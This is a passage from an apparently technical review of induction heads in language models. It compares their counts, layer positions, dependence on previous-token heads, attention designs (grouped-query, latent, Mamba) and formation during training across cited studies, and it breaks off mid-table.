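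Venkatesh's heatmaps fit Xu's idea better. Pythia-160M has one dominant cell, while Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B have more high-scoring heads, scattered more widely, and no clearly dominant layer. *Reading Without a Reader* also finds induction concentrated in a few heads of Pythia-160M. In Olsson and colleagues' work, scores are less sharply distributed in the full-size models than in the small ones. These observations suggest that larger models have more heads with intermediate scores, but not that their strongest heads are weaker.

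For models of about 8 billion parameters, the evidence comes from removing heads in order of their prefix-matching scores. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples of word pairs, such as a fruit and an animal, and asked it to label another pair. The labels were nonsense words, so the model had to learn them from the examples. It was right 99.4% of the time. Removing the top 1% of heads, about 10, lowered this to 96.2%, and removing the top 3%, about 31, lowered it to 69.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at 98.3%.

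The heads ranked from about 11th to 31st clearly matter for this task, at least once the top ten are removed. But on a task with repeated letters, removing just the first 1% of heads cut accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%. The number of heads that seem to matter therefore depends on the task, even within one model. Neither task tests the literal repetition that defines an induction head.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) removed the top 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads by induction score in each of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the probability each model gave to the token that had followed the earlier copy. Removing these heads lowered this probability more than removing random heads did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads. The effect generally grew with the number of heads removed, most clearly in Llama.

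This result fits the spreading hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The top 100 heads are almost 10% of Llama's 1,024, and about three times the number that score above 0.3 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Removing 50 or 100 random heads also sometimes changed the model's predictions substantially. The median difference between removing top-ranked heads and removing random ones was only 0.0000352 in absolute terms. Heads far down the ranking may contribute to induction, or the model may work less well without a tenth of its heads.

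Part of induction may happen outside the attention heads. Luick added up how much each part of Gemma-2-2B contributed to the signal 63 positions after the altered token, and found that attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally. MLPs can't move information between positions, so they must be amplifying or transforming what attention brought there. If the balance between attention and MLPs changes with model size, the same number of induction heads could support different amounts of induction in different models.

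## Which layers hold induction heads

In language models with 16 or more layers, the strongest induction heads are mostly in the first half of the model, after the first two layers. In small models, they are in or near the last layer. Both patterns have exceptions, and the heads within a single model can be spread widely across layers.

Xu counts layers from 0, while the OPT-66B study counts from 1. Layer numbers below start at 0 unless noted. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so it runs from 0 to 0.94 in a 16-layer model. Counting from 1 would add about 0.08 to every depth in a 12-layer model and about 0.03 in a 40-layer one.

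### How the position changes with model size

Olsson and colleagues plotted each head's prefix-matching score against its layer, and the pattern differs by type of model:

- In small models without MLPs, which have up to six layers, induction heads form in the last layer.
- In small models with MLPs, they form mostly in the second-to-last layer once the model has five or six layers, at a relative depth of 0.60 or 0.67.
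- In the full-scale models they form earlier, and in the 24-layer and 40-layer models most of them are before the halfway point.

For the larger models, the plots highlight a sample of 100 heads out of 1,152 and 1,600, chosen to favour high scorers. The sample is good enough to locate the strong heads but gives little information about the weak ones. The plots also use prefix matching alone, so they include any copy-suppression heads. Those heads probably come late, so including them would make induction heads look deeper than they are and can't explain the early placement.

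Yin and Steinhardt found much the same in their 12 models. The top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score are generally in early-middle layers, and function vector heads are slightly deeper. In the smallest models, the top 2% is only one to three heads. Lieberum found his candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo "mostly starting in the mid-depth region", and the heatmap in *FlexModel* shows candidates in the middle layers.

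### Named heads and their relative depth

"Early-middle" and "mid-depth" are judgements made by eye from plots. Several studies also name individual heads, which allows a more exact comparison.

| Model | Layers | Layers of the named induction heads | Relative depth | How the heads were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-type, 124M | 12 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0.58, 0.67 (four heads) | selectivity of at least 50× (Xu) |
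| Pythia 160M | 12 | 5, 8 | 0.42, 0.67 | induction is the strongest pattern (Xu) |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 7, 8, 11 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.46 | 3 of the 11 heads with at least 50× (Xu) |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 4, 7, 7 | 0.25, 0.44, 0.44 | selectivity of at least 50× (Xu) |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 2, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.75 | selectivity of at least 50× (Xu) |
| OLMoE | 16 | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.56, 0.75 | selectivity of at least 50× (Xu) |
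| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21 | 0.44 | example head (Lieberum) |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | 12 | 0.38 | example head (Lieberum) |
| Anthropic 13B | 40 | 7, 8, 21 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.53 | example heads (Olsson and colleagues) |

Olsson and colleagues give two different layers for the head in the last row, which matches abstract patterns. A table in their paper lists it at layer 8 of 40, but their text places it at layer 26, a relative depth of 0.65. If the text is right, two of their three examples are past the halfway point. They picked these heads to illustrate behaviours, so the examples don't contradict the claim that most induction heads in that model come earlier.

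The GPT-2-type model, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE have complete lists of induction heads under the same 50× rule. Together they have 15 induction heads, at relative depths from 0.13 to 0.75, with seven in the first half of their model and eight in the second. All five of the GPT-2-type model's heads are in the second half. The other three models have 16 layers each. Seven of their ten heads are in the first half, and the average relative depth of the ten is 0.43.

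"Early-middle" describes the average strong head in models with 16 or more layers, but not every head, and it does not fit the 12-layer GPT-2-type model. The answer can also depend heavily on one weak head. In OLMo 1B, the induction head in layer 12 only just passes the cutoff. Without it, all of the model's induction heads would be in roughly the first quarter of the layers, which is earlier than "early-middle" suggests.

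Relative depth also makes some models look more different than they are. Layer 8 is two thirds of the way through a 12-layer model and one third of the way through a 24-layer one. The six models in the table with 12 to 24 layers have 20 named heads, and 16 of them are in layers 4 to 9. The heads in larger models may therefore be relatively closer to the front partly because they stay at similar layer numbers while the model gets longer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the example in GPT-2 XL is at layer 21.

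Labelling each head by its strongest pattern distorts both the count of induction heads and the record of which layers hold them. Xu tracked attention sinks by layer in the three 1-billion-parameter models. Layers 0 and 1 never contained any, and the first sinks appeared in the middle of the network and spread outwards. By the end of training, all 8 heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B attended most selectively to the first token, as did all 16 in layer 4 of OLMo 1B. Each of these layers contains an induction head from the table. Giving every head one label would leave both layers with no induction heads, and would omit one of the two heads that do nearly all the induction in OLMo 1B.

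### The previous-token head comes first

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the earliest layer that can hold one is layer 1, the second layer.

Small models trained on synthetic tasks form induction heads in a later layer than previous-token heads. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found that a two-layer model's loss dropped at around step 200, just as the heads in layer 0 became previous-token heads and those in layer 1 became induction heads. One-layer models failed the task.

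Previous-token heads and induction heads need not be connected one to one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found three previous-token heads in the first layer of a two-layer model. Each alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest second-layer induction heads above chance accuracy, so the previous-token heads are partly redundant.

Previous-token heads are more spread out in larger models. Xu screened the three 1-billion-parameter models for heads whose strongest pattern is attention to the previous token, with a selectivity of at least 100×. Xu then removed all of these heads and ran the usual induction test on 2,000 sequences. The third column lists the layers in order of selectivity, strongest head first.

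| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Layers of the four strongest | Layers of the induction heads | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 3, 6, 3, 1 | 4, 7, 7 | 81 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 11, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 4, 12 | 20 | 0 |
| OLMoE | 8 | 8, 0, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 96 | 6 |

Xu describes previous-token heads as concentrated in layers 0 to 3. This holds for 7 of the 12 heads in the third column, but the strongest one in OLMo 1B is in layer 11 and the strongest in OLMoE is in layer 8. A head can only supply information to later layers, so OLMo 1B's strongest previous-token head can't contribute to the induction heads in layers 2 and 4, which must rely on weaker heads in layers 0 and 1. High selectivity for the previous token doesn't show that a head is part of the induction circuit.

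In all three models, at least one strong previous-token head precedes the first induction head, as the circuit requires. In Pythia 1B, the most selective previous-token head is in layer 3 and the first induction head is in layer 4. In the three smaller models, the first named induction head similarly comes one or two layers after the most selective previous-token head, which is in layer 6 of the GPT-2-type model, layer 3 of Pythia 160M and layer 5 of Pythia 410M. OLMo 1B and OLMoE don't follow this pattern, so it may be specific to some model families or a coincidence.

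Induction disappears almost completely in the removal experiment, but the control may not be valid. Xu reports that removing random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 4.40% in Pythia 1B, 2.20% in OLMo 1B and 1.30% in OLMoE. Xu gives exactly the same figures as controls for removing the induction heads, a different experiment that removed only three or four heads, mostly from other layers. Xu probably reused them. If so, we don't know what removing eight or nine random heads from the early layers would do. It might also disrupt induction, because damage to early layers often harms a model in general ways.

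The other problem is that some heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE pass both the previous-token screen and the induction screen, so Xu removed some induction heads along with the previous-token heads. Pythia 1B has no such overlap, which makes it the cleanest of the three tests, but removing random heads also changes accuracy most erratically in that model.

The theory and the small-model experiments are therefore better evidence that previous-token heads are necessary than the removals in the 1-billion-parameter models, although the removals also support this. There is also some evidence that previous-token heads are redundant in a larger, GPT-2-type model. Removing any one of three previous-token heads (two in layer 1 and one in layer 6) lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, whereas removing any one of three induction heads in layer 8 lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

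### Why large models don't wait for the last layers

The lower bound fully explains the position in a two-layer model, where only layer 1 is available. It doesn't explain why a six-layer model without MLPs also has its induction heads in the last layer, when layers 1 to 4 could also hold them. Olsson and colleagues report the pattern without giving a cause. One guess is that later layers without MLPs can do little with a copied token except pass it on, so the model loses nothing by copying in the last layer, which can read everything the earlier layers have written.

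In a deep model, later layers may have more use for an induction head's output. This is also conjecture, but a few observations fit it. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 7 of their 40-layer model that helps with translation by attending to the word in the other language that should come next. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and attending to the right word doesn't always raise the logit of its translation. They guess that later layers need to process the head's output further. The literal copying head, in layer 21, scores 0.89 for copying, which would fit if heads nearer the model's output write to it more directly. But the pattern-matching head scores 0.69, so if it really is in layer 8, an early head can also copy quite directly.

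Some other heads depend on earlier induction heads. Copy-suppression heads, for example, need them to act on repeated text. Function vector heads are deeper than induction heads on average. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that this may be because function vector heads do more abstract work. Their evidence shows only that function vector heads tend to come later, not that they use the output of induction heads.

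Nothing prevents a model from having induction heads late as well as early, and Claude Haiku 3.5 has them throughout.

Training history can also determine the position. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models of the 3-billion-parameter class, each of which applies 36 layers to its input. They trained all three on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

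- The baseline had all 36 layers from the start.
- The grown model started with 4 layers. At intervals during training, the researchers copied a block of 4 layers from the middle of the network and inserted the copies, which then trained independently, until the model had 36.
- The looped model had only 28 distinct layers and ran a block of 8 of them twice.

Kapl and colleagues took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (the top 2%) in each finished model and traced them back through training. In the grown model, these heads descend from four heads in the original 4-layer network. Ten of them come from two heads in layer 2 that already had high scores before the first copying. As a result, strong induction heads recur at the same position in layers separated by multiples of four, starting in the first eight layers and continuing into the later ones. The looped model repeats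 its strong heads across the two passes through its shared block, while the baseline has no such repetition.

This shows that the architecture doesn't require induction heads to be in the early-middle layers. Copies that end up deep in the network can remain strong induction heads, though they may need some retraining, since prefix matching fell briefly after the early rounds of copying and then recovered. This result also fits the small-model results, because layer 2 is the second-to-last layer of a 4-layer network. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which don't copy their layers. In those models, the position may depend on where training happens to form the circuit first. Across its six training runs, Xu's smallest model used heads in different layers to retrieve the code word.

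The design of the attention block may also affect which layers hold induction heads. *Through the Bottleneck* found all five induction heads of a model with compressed keys and values in a single layer.

### OPT-66B and the later position

OPT-66B, the largest model in these surveys, seems to go against the trend of large models having their induction heads early. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, its high prefix-matching scores begin only at layer 31 of 64, and most of its high copying scores begin at layer 41. These are relative depths of 0.47 and 0.63 (the study counts layers from 1). In the 40-layer Anthropic model, most of the heads with high prefix-matching scores have already appeared by a relative depth of about 0.47.

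Induction heads appear later in OPT-66B than in the Anthropic models, partly because the two studies identified them differently. Olsson and colleagues used prefix matching alone, whereas Bansal and colleagues looked for heads that also had high copying scores, which favour heads near the output. When the models are compared on prefix matching alone, the high-scoring heads are still later in OPT-66B.

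Bansal and colleagues also sum a token's attention to all its earlier matches instead of averaging it. On any given input, this multiplies every head's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which layers contain the highest-scoring heads.

The test input is a more plausible cause. Bansal and colleagues used repeated sequences with total lengths from 100 to 892 tokens, while Olsson and colleagues used about 100. Long inputs lower the scores of heads that have only a moderate preference for the matching token. If OPT-66B's earlier induction heads are of that kind, the longer inputs would hide them. The written procedure also has no start token, and leaving it out can lower the scores of real induction heads. These effects would explain the difference only if both were stronger in early layers, and neither paper has data on that.

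The choice of heads to plot probably matters less. Bansal and colleagues show all 4,608 heads on a heatmap, where a reader can easily overlook a few early heads with middling scores. Olsson and colleagues highlight 100 heads per model, and because that sample favours high scorers, it should include most of the strong heads in the later layers.

The difference could also be real. OPT, like GPT-2, adds position information to the vectors that the layers share, which allows the pointer-arithmetic mechanism. Models of this kind may form induction heads deeper, and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model also has late ones. The rest of the table gives this idea little support, though. Pythia 160M uses rotary encoding and has one of its two named heads just as deep, in layer 8 of 12, and GPT-2 XL, which adds position information as OPT does, has a clear induction head in its first half.

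## How the design of attention changes the count

Position encoding may affect which layers hold induction heads. Developers also vary how heads get their keys and values, mostly to save memory, and this affects what counts as one head when researchers remove heads.

### Three ways to supply keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2, OPT and Pythia use, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Generating text one token at a time with this design takes a lot of memory, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, for every head in every layer, to avoid recomputing them.

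Grouped-query attention reduces this storage by making several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and n key-value sets, each set serves r = h/n query heads. Counting from 0, query head i uses set g = ⌊i/r⌋ (i/r rounded down):

result for head i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) · V_g

Here d is the length of a query or key vector. In standard attention, every head has its own key-value set, so g = i. Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B use grouped-query attention. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value sets per layer.

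Each query head still has its own attention pattern and output weights, so attention-based surveys count query heads. The figure of roughly 31 induction heads in Llama-3-8B is a count of this kind.

Sharing keys between heads could affect which heads become induction heads. In grouped-query attention, all the query heads in a group use the same keys, so once those keys encode the token before each position, any head in the group can learn to search for it. Induction heads might therefore cluster within groups. Listing the induction heads of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 by group would test this.

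Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeek-V2 model, compresses keys and values instead of sharing them. Each layer turns the vector x at a position into a shorter vector c, and all the heads in the layer build their keys and values from c:

c = norm(W_D x)

value for head i = W_V,i c

key for head i = [W_K,i c ; RoPE(W_R,i x)]

The key has two parts joined end to end. The first comes from c, and the second comes directly from x and carries position through rotary encoding (RoPE). Every head has its own keys and values, as in the standard design, but the values and the first part of the keys can contain only what c preserves.

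### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models by counting the removals needed to destroy 80% of induction.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value sets per layer | Removals needed | Query heads silenced, if each removal silences a whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 12 | over 20 | over 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
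| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 to 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 6 | 14 to 42 |

Qwen2.5-7B needs 6 removals, while Pythia-1.4B, a fifth of its size, needs 22. Venkatesh found the same contrast on two other tasks, completing sentences with the right name and recalling facts. He or she concludes that attention design predicts how concentrated a circuit is more reliably than parameter count does.

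The main problem with this comparison is that one removal disables a larger share of a layer's heads in some models than in others, as the last column of the table shows. Venkatesh notes that removing one key-value head disables every query head that shares it. That is half of a layer's heads in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, but 1 head in 32 in Pythia-6.9B.

The paper doesn't link to its code, but its results suggest that each Qwen2.5 removal silenced a whole group. On the name task, the five most important heads were heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and heads 1 to 5 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B. All five belong to the same group in each model, which would be unlikely if each removal had silenced a single query head. If each removal silenced a group, every head in the group would get about the same score, as the lists show.

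Removing a second head from a group that is already silent changes nothing, so the removal that takes the damage past 80% must come from a new group. The two removals in Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore silenced two groups of 7 heads, or 14 heads. The six removals in each larger model silenced between two and six groups. That is 12 to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 6 heads per group, and 14 to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.

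Counted this way, the gap between the two families mostly disappears. The removals silenced 5.7% of the heads in Pythia-1.4B and 2.7% in Pythia-6.9B. In the Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, they silenced 4.2%, between 3.6% and 10.7%, and between 1.8% and 5.4%.

This means that we can't compare the removal counts directly. It doesn't show that Qwen2.5 has as many induction heads as Pythia, because a silenced group may contain one induction head and six heads with other functions.

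A fairer test would silence single query heads in a grouped model. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* did something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B by setting the attention weights of selected heads to zero, which leaves the rest of the group working. Removing the top induction head had little effect on the model's ability to detect patterns in the prompt's examples, but removing more than three largely disabled it. This supports the idea that a few query heads can provide most of an ability in a grouped model. However, removing about ten heads barely affected Llama-3-8B on Crosbie and Shutova's word-pair task, so the effect varies by task.

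The Qwen2.5 results on the other tasks may also partly reflect general damage to the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important group was in layer 0 on both the name and fact tasks, and every later layer depends on that layer's output. Venkatesh's control on the name task removed a random head from the middle layers, so it can't rule out that removing any large part of layer 0 would have had the same effect.

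The attention heatmaps are better evidence for Venkatesh's conclusion, because they don't depend on removing heads. Qwen2.5-7B has fewer high-scoring heads than Pythia-6.9B, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the high scores cluster around layers 14 to 20. But the heatmaps can't show why the families differ. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention would take matched models trained with and without grouping. The tokenizer could matter a good deal on random tokens, since Qwen2.5's vocabulary is about three times the size of Pythia's.

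Models with standard attention also vary a lot. When Wang removed the five strongest induction heads, the gain from a repeated block fell by 60.8% in GPT-2 small, 41.3% in Pythia-2.8B, 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Because models with the same design differ this much, three models per family are too few to attribute the contrast to grouping.

Model size seems to matter as well. The number of removals rises with size in both families, except between the two larger Qwen2.5 models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* also found that circuit size correlates with model size. Both size and attention design may affect how many heads contribute, but the evidence doesn't establish which matters more.

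### Does Pythia-160M do induction?

Venkatesh reports that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit. Xu found two induction heads in the same model, head 2 of layer 8 and head 0 of layer 5, and removing both cut accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. The two studies used similar inputs, so they probably disagree because they measured success differently.

| Study | Input | Measure | Result for Pythia-160M |
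|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | 200 random sequences with one A B pair and a final A | loss on B, compared with chance | 7.7 nats worse than chance |
| Xu | 2,000 random sequences of 256 tokens with one A B pair and a final A | how often B is the top prediction | 4.7% of sequences |
| Wang | a start token and two copies of 128 random tokens | loss on the first copy minus loss on the second | 17.2 nats better on the second copy |

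Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average. Accuracy depends only on which token the model ranks first. A model can therefore rank B first on 4.7% of sequences, several hundred times the rate of random guessing, and still have a very high average loss because it gives B almost no probability on the other sequences.

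Pythia-160M seems to make such mistakes on random text. In Wang's test, its loss on the first copy of the block, where nothing is predictable, was 24.55 nats, compared with 12.78 for Pythia-2.8B. A model that gave every token in Pythia's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. On the second copy, Pythia-160M's loss fell to 7.33 nats, so it clearly uses the repetition, even though it is badly calibrated on random tokens.

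This makes uniform guessing a poor baseline for Venkatesh's test. If "chance" means equal probability for every token, the reported result implies a loss of about 18.5 nats on B. That is much worse than chance but about 6 nats better than the model's loss on unpredictable tokens in Wang's test. The two tests use different inputs, so the 6-nat difference is only suggestive. A better baseline would be the same model's loss on the same sequences with the earlier A B pair removed.

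The baseline may also explain why removing up to 20 heads caused no meaningful damage. The test measures damage as a share of the model's advantage over chance, and here that advantage is negative. An 80% loss therefore has no clear meaning, and "over 20" isn't a count of induction heads.

The attention scores fit Xu's result better. Venkatesh's own heatmap for Pythia-160M has one dominant head in layer 8, and Wang's five strongest induction heads in this model include both of Xu's. Removing those five heads eliminated 60% of the gain from repetition. The model also did well on Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task.

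Pythia-160M has induction heads, probably at least two, but how much they help on ordinary text is less clear. Yin and Steinhardt tested how removing heads affects a model's gain from context. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gain no more than removing random heads did. Removing them had a clear effect in models with more than 345 million.

### One model with latent attention

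The evidence on latent attention comes from a single model in *Through the Bottleneck*. The model has 114 million parameters and 24 layers of 8 heads, for a total of 192 heads. It was trained on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned on short children's stories. The paper classifies five heads as induction heads, all in layer 12, with scores from 0.19 to 0.25. Its heatmap shows no comparable signal in any other layer.

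The researchers suggest that compression causes this clustering. An induction head's keys and values need to work together, and both come from the same compressed vector, so it may be efficient for all the induction heads to share one layer's vector.

Induction heads may have gathered in one layer because space in the compressed vector was scarce, but other results in the paper don't support this strongly. If space were scarce, the vector should be nearly full. The average layer needed only about 59 of the vector's 128 dimensions to keep 99% of the compression matrix's strength (the sum of its squared singular values). Three layers used markedly more, but layer 12 wasn't one of them.

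Compression discards some of the token information an induction head copies. At layer 12, a simple classifier could identify the current token from the compressed vector 73% of the time, compared with 97% from the full vector. The researchers didn't test whether the compressed vector also keeps the record of the previous token, which the induction head's keys need. The part of the key that comes directly from x could carry that record without compression.

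Induction heads can also cluster without compression. Four of the five in Xu's GPT-2-type model are in layer 8, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models. *Through the Bottleneck* contrasts its result with that earlier work, where the heads were spread across layers, but the models differ in size and training data, and the researchers trained no matching model with standard attention.

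The scores also come from story text instead of random tokens, and the study didn't measure what the heads write or what happens to induction when they are removed. The layer order does fit the two-step circuit, because the three strongest previous-token heads are in layers 2, 3 and 10, all before layer 12.

One model is enough to show that latent attention allows heads with an induction-like pattern to form, but not that it usually puts them in one layer or changes how many there are. Xu's smallest model used different layers for the same retrieval task in different training runs, so even repeating this experiment with new starting weights might give a different answer. A useful test would train several models of each design on the same data and apply the same scores to all of them, much as the researchers recommend.

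### Induction without attention heads

Mamba is a language model design with no attention. It is a state-space model, which means it reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the design, used induction as a test, training two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and testing them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. This kind of test can show whether a model performs induction but not how.

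Each Mamba layer mixes information between positions in two ways. A short convolution combines the vectors of the current token and the three before it, and the result then updates the state:

c_i = f(x_i, x_(i−1), x_(i−2), x_(i−3))

h_i = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i)

Here x_i is the layer's input at position i, c_i is the output of the convolution and h_i is the state. F_a controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, F_b controls what it adds, and ∘ is element-wise multiplication.

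Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction through Mamba-130M. They ran the model on text containing A B ... A, replaced one internal quantity at a time with its value from a corrupted version of the text, and measured how far the logit of B dropped. The experiment had three steps:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 of 24 mattered most, layer 20 mattered less, and the others hardly mattered.
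2. They replaced the convolution outputs that feed the state in layer 17. The important one was at the token after B.
3. They replaced the inputs to that convolution. Both A and B mattered.

The convolution combines A and B one position after B, the state carries the pair forward, and the second A retrieves B. The convolution does the job of the previous-token head, and the state does that of the induction head. The researchers describe this as the same algorithm that transformers use, although they compared the two circuits only qualitatively. They chose Pythia-160M as the transformer for comparison because it has a similar size and the same tokenizer and training data. This makes the pairing better controlled than Pythia and Qwen2.5.

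In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in small models they trained. Each input was a list of 32 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model had to produce the matching value. The researchers corrupted the key in the list, then restored the original vector at one position between the first and second layers to see where the missing information was.

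In the attention model, restoring the vector at the value's position brought the probability of the right answer back to 100%, so the first layer had copied the key's identity to the value, as a previous-token head does. In the largest Mamba, restoring the vector at the value's position left the probability at about 5%. Restoring it at the final position brought the probability back to 90%, the same as with no corruption, so the first layer alone had already retrieved the answer.

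One layer is enough for Mamba because its convolution gives the state access to neighbouring tokens, much like the altered keys that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer transformers. Mamba failed the task when Arora and colleagues narrowed the convolution to a single token, and began to work at a width of two, the smallest that includes the previous token.

Mamba doesn't always use this mechanism, though. On a second task, where a key and its value could be several tokens apart, Mamba models without a convolution still learned to answer. They used two layers and stored the key's identity at the value, much as a transformer would.

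Counting induction heads in Mamba doesn't make sense, because a Mamba layer has no separate units that each assign attention weights to earlier tokens. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an implicit attention matrix, which estimates how strongly each earlier token influences each later position through Mamba's state. The paper describes this matrix as an average over "heads", but those heads come from the approximation, so a count of them wouldn't be comparable with a count in a transformer.

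The scores would also need to change. The implicit weights don't pass through a softmax, so they don't have to add up to 1, and a cutoff of 0.3 or 50× would lose its usual meaning. Mamba-130M also stores A and B together at the token after B, so a score that measured influence from B's own position could miss the mechanism.

Mamba models have no attention heads, so their number of induction heads is undefined rather than zero. Researchers can still measure how well a Mamba model performs induction, which layers it depends on, and how much disrupting those layers reduces performance. In Mamba-130M, the main layer is layer 17.

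## Whether the count is stable across training, random seeds and fine-tuning

Most surveys count induction heads in one fully trained copy of each model. The count could differ at an earlier checkpoint, in a copy trained from different starting weights, or after fine-tuning.

### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly and early in every ordinary model with more than one layer. Later papers summarise the timing differently, with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* giving 2 to 5 billion training tokens and Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, giving 1 to 3 billion. Both ranges are very early in long training runs, such as those of the Pythia models (300 billion tokens) and OLMo 1B (about 3 trillion).

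Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. In all seven, the average score of the top 2% of heads rises sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after 2.1 billion tokens of training. It then stays level or falls slightly.

Using the 50× selectivity cutoff, Xu finds that induction heads form within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. These figures depend partly on which checkpoints Xu could score. The 2.1% for Pythia 1B is the checkpoint at 6.3 billion tokens, and the previous one in Xu's main series is at 1.1 billion. Xu's noise-floor measurements include an extra checkpoint at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), where one head already has a selectivity of 125×. Pythia 1B therefore has an induction head by that point, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. OLMoE's first published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and at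 least five heads already pass the cutoff there.

Percentages of training are also misleading when runs differ in length. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, the outputs of the five induction heads began to vary strongly with the input between steps 800 and 1,000 (Xu). That is about 5% of the first 17,600 steps, and the percentage is this high because the whole run covered only about 10 billion tokens.

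### What sets the timing

Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models, most with two layers of eight heads, for 1 billion tokens each. They varied the batch size (how many texts the model sees per training step) and the context size (how many tokens each text has). They followed the highest prefix-matching score in each model and defined emergence as the point where that score starts to climb. This formula predicts the number of training tokens at that point:

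N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

A formula based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads emerge during training. When the batch size doubles, induction heads need about 1.5 times as many tokens to emerge but about 23% fewer training steps. Model size isn't in the formula because it made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, the predicted and observed values have a correlation of 0.986. The timing also barely changed across three random seeds in the six settings that the researchers repeated.

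Pythia uses batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. This fits the other evidence. The score should start to rise before step 1,000, and the induction head that ends up strongest in Pythia 1B has a selectivity of only 4× at step 512.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them on natural text. When Aoyama and colleagues cut the share of texts containing a repeated pair, the score began to rise at about the same time but rose more slowly.

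They then trained 60 models on artificial text that imitated which words follow which in real text, while controlling two quantities. The frequency P_A is the share of tokens that are the second A in an A B ... A pattern. The reliability P_B is how often B comes next in those cases. The boundary between models that form induction heads and models that don't is roughly

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

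On this line, the fitted model predicts a highest prefix-matching score of 0.5. B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens complete an A B ... A pattern, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. These models had contexts of 64 tokens, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to full-size models.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested the effect of real training data by retraining Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential training samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or held back the formation of induction heads, and repeating those samples sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. The induction scores in all versions eventually reached similar levels.

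Neither study counts heads, but both suggest that differences in data and batch size affect a survey of finished models less than a survey of early checkpoints. By the end of a normal training run, every model is far past the point where induction heads form.

### Heads that lose the induction pattern

The set of induction heads keeps changing after they form. Xu applied the 50× cutoff to every head at each checkpoint and compared the first heads to pass with those that pass at the end. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The head counts below are derived from these overlaps and the paper's other results.

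| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | In both | Dropped out | Joined later | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
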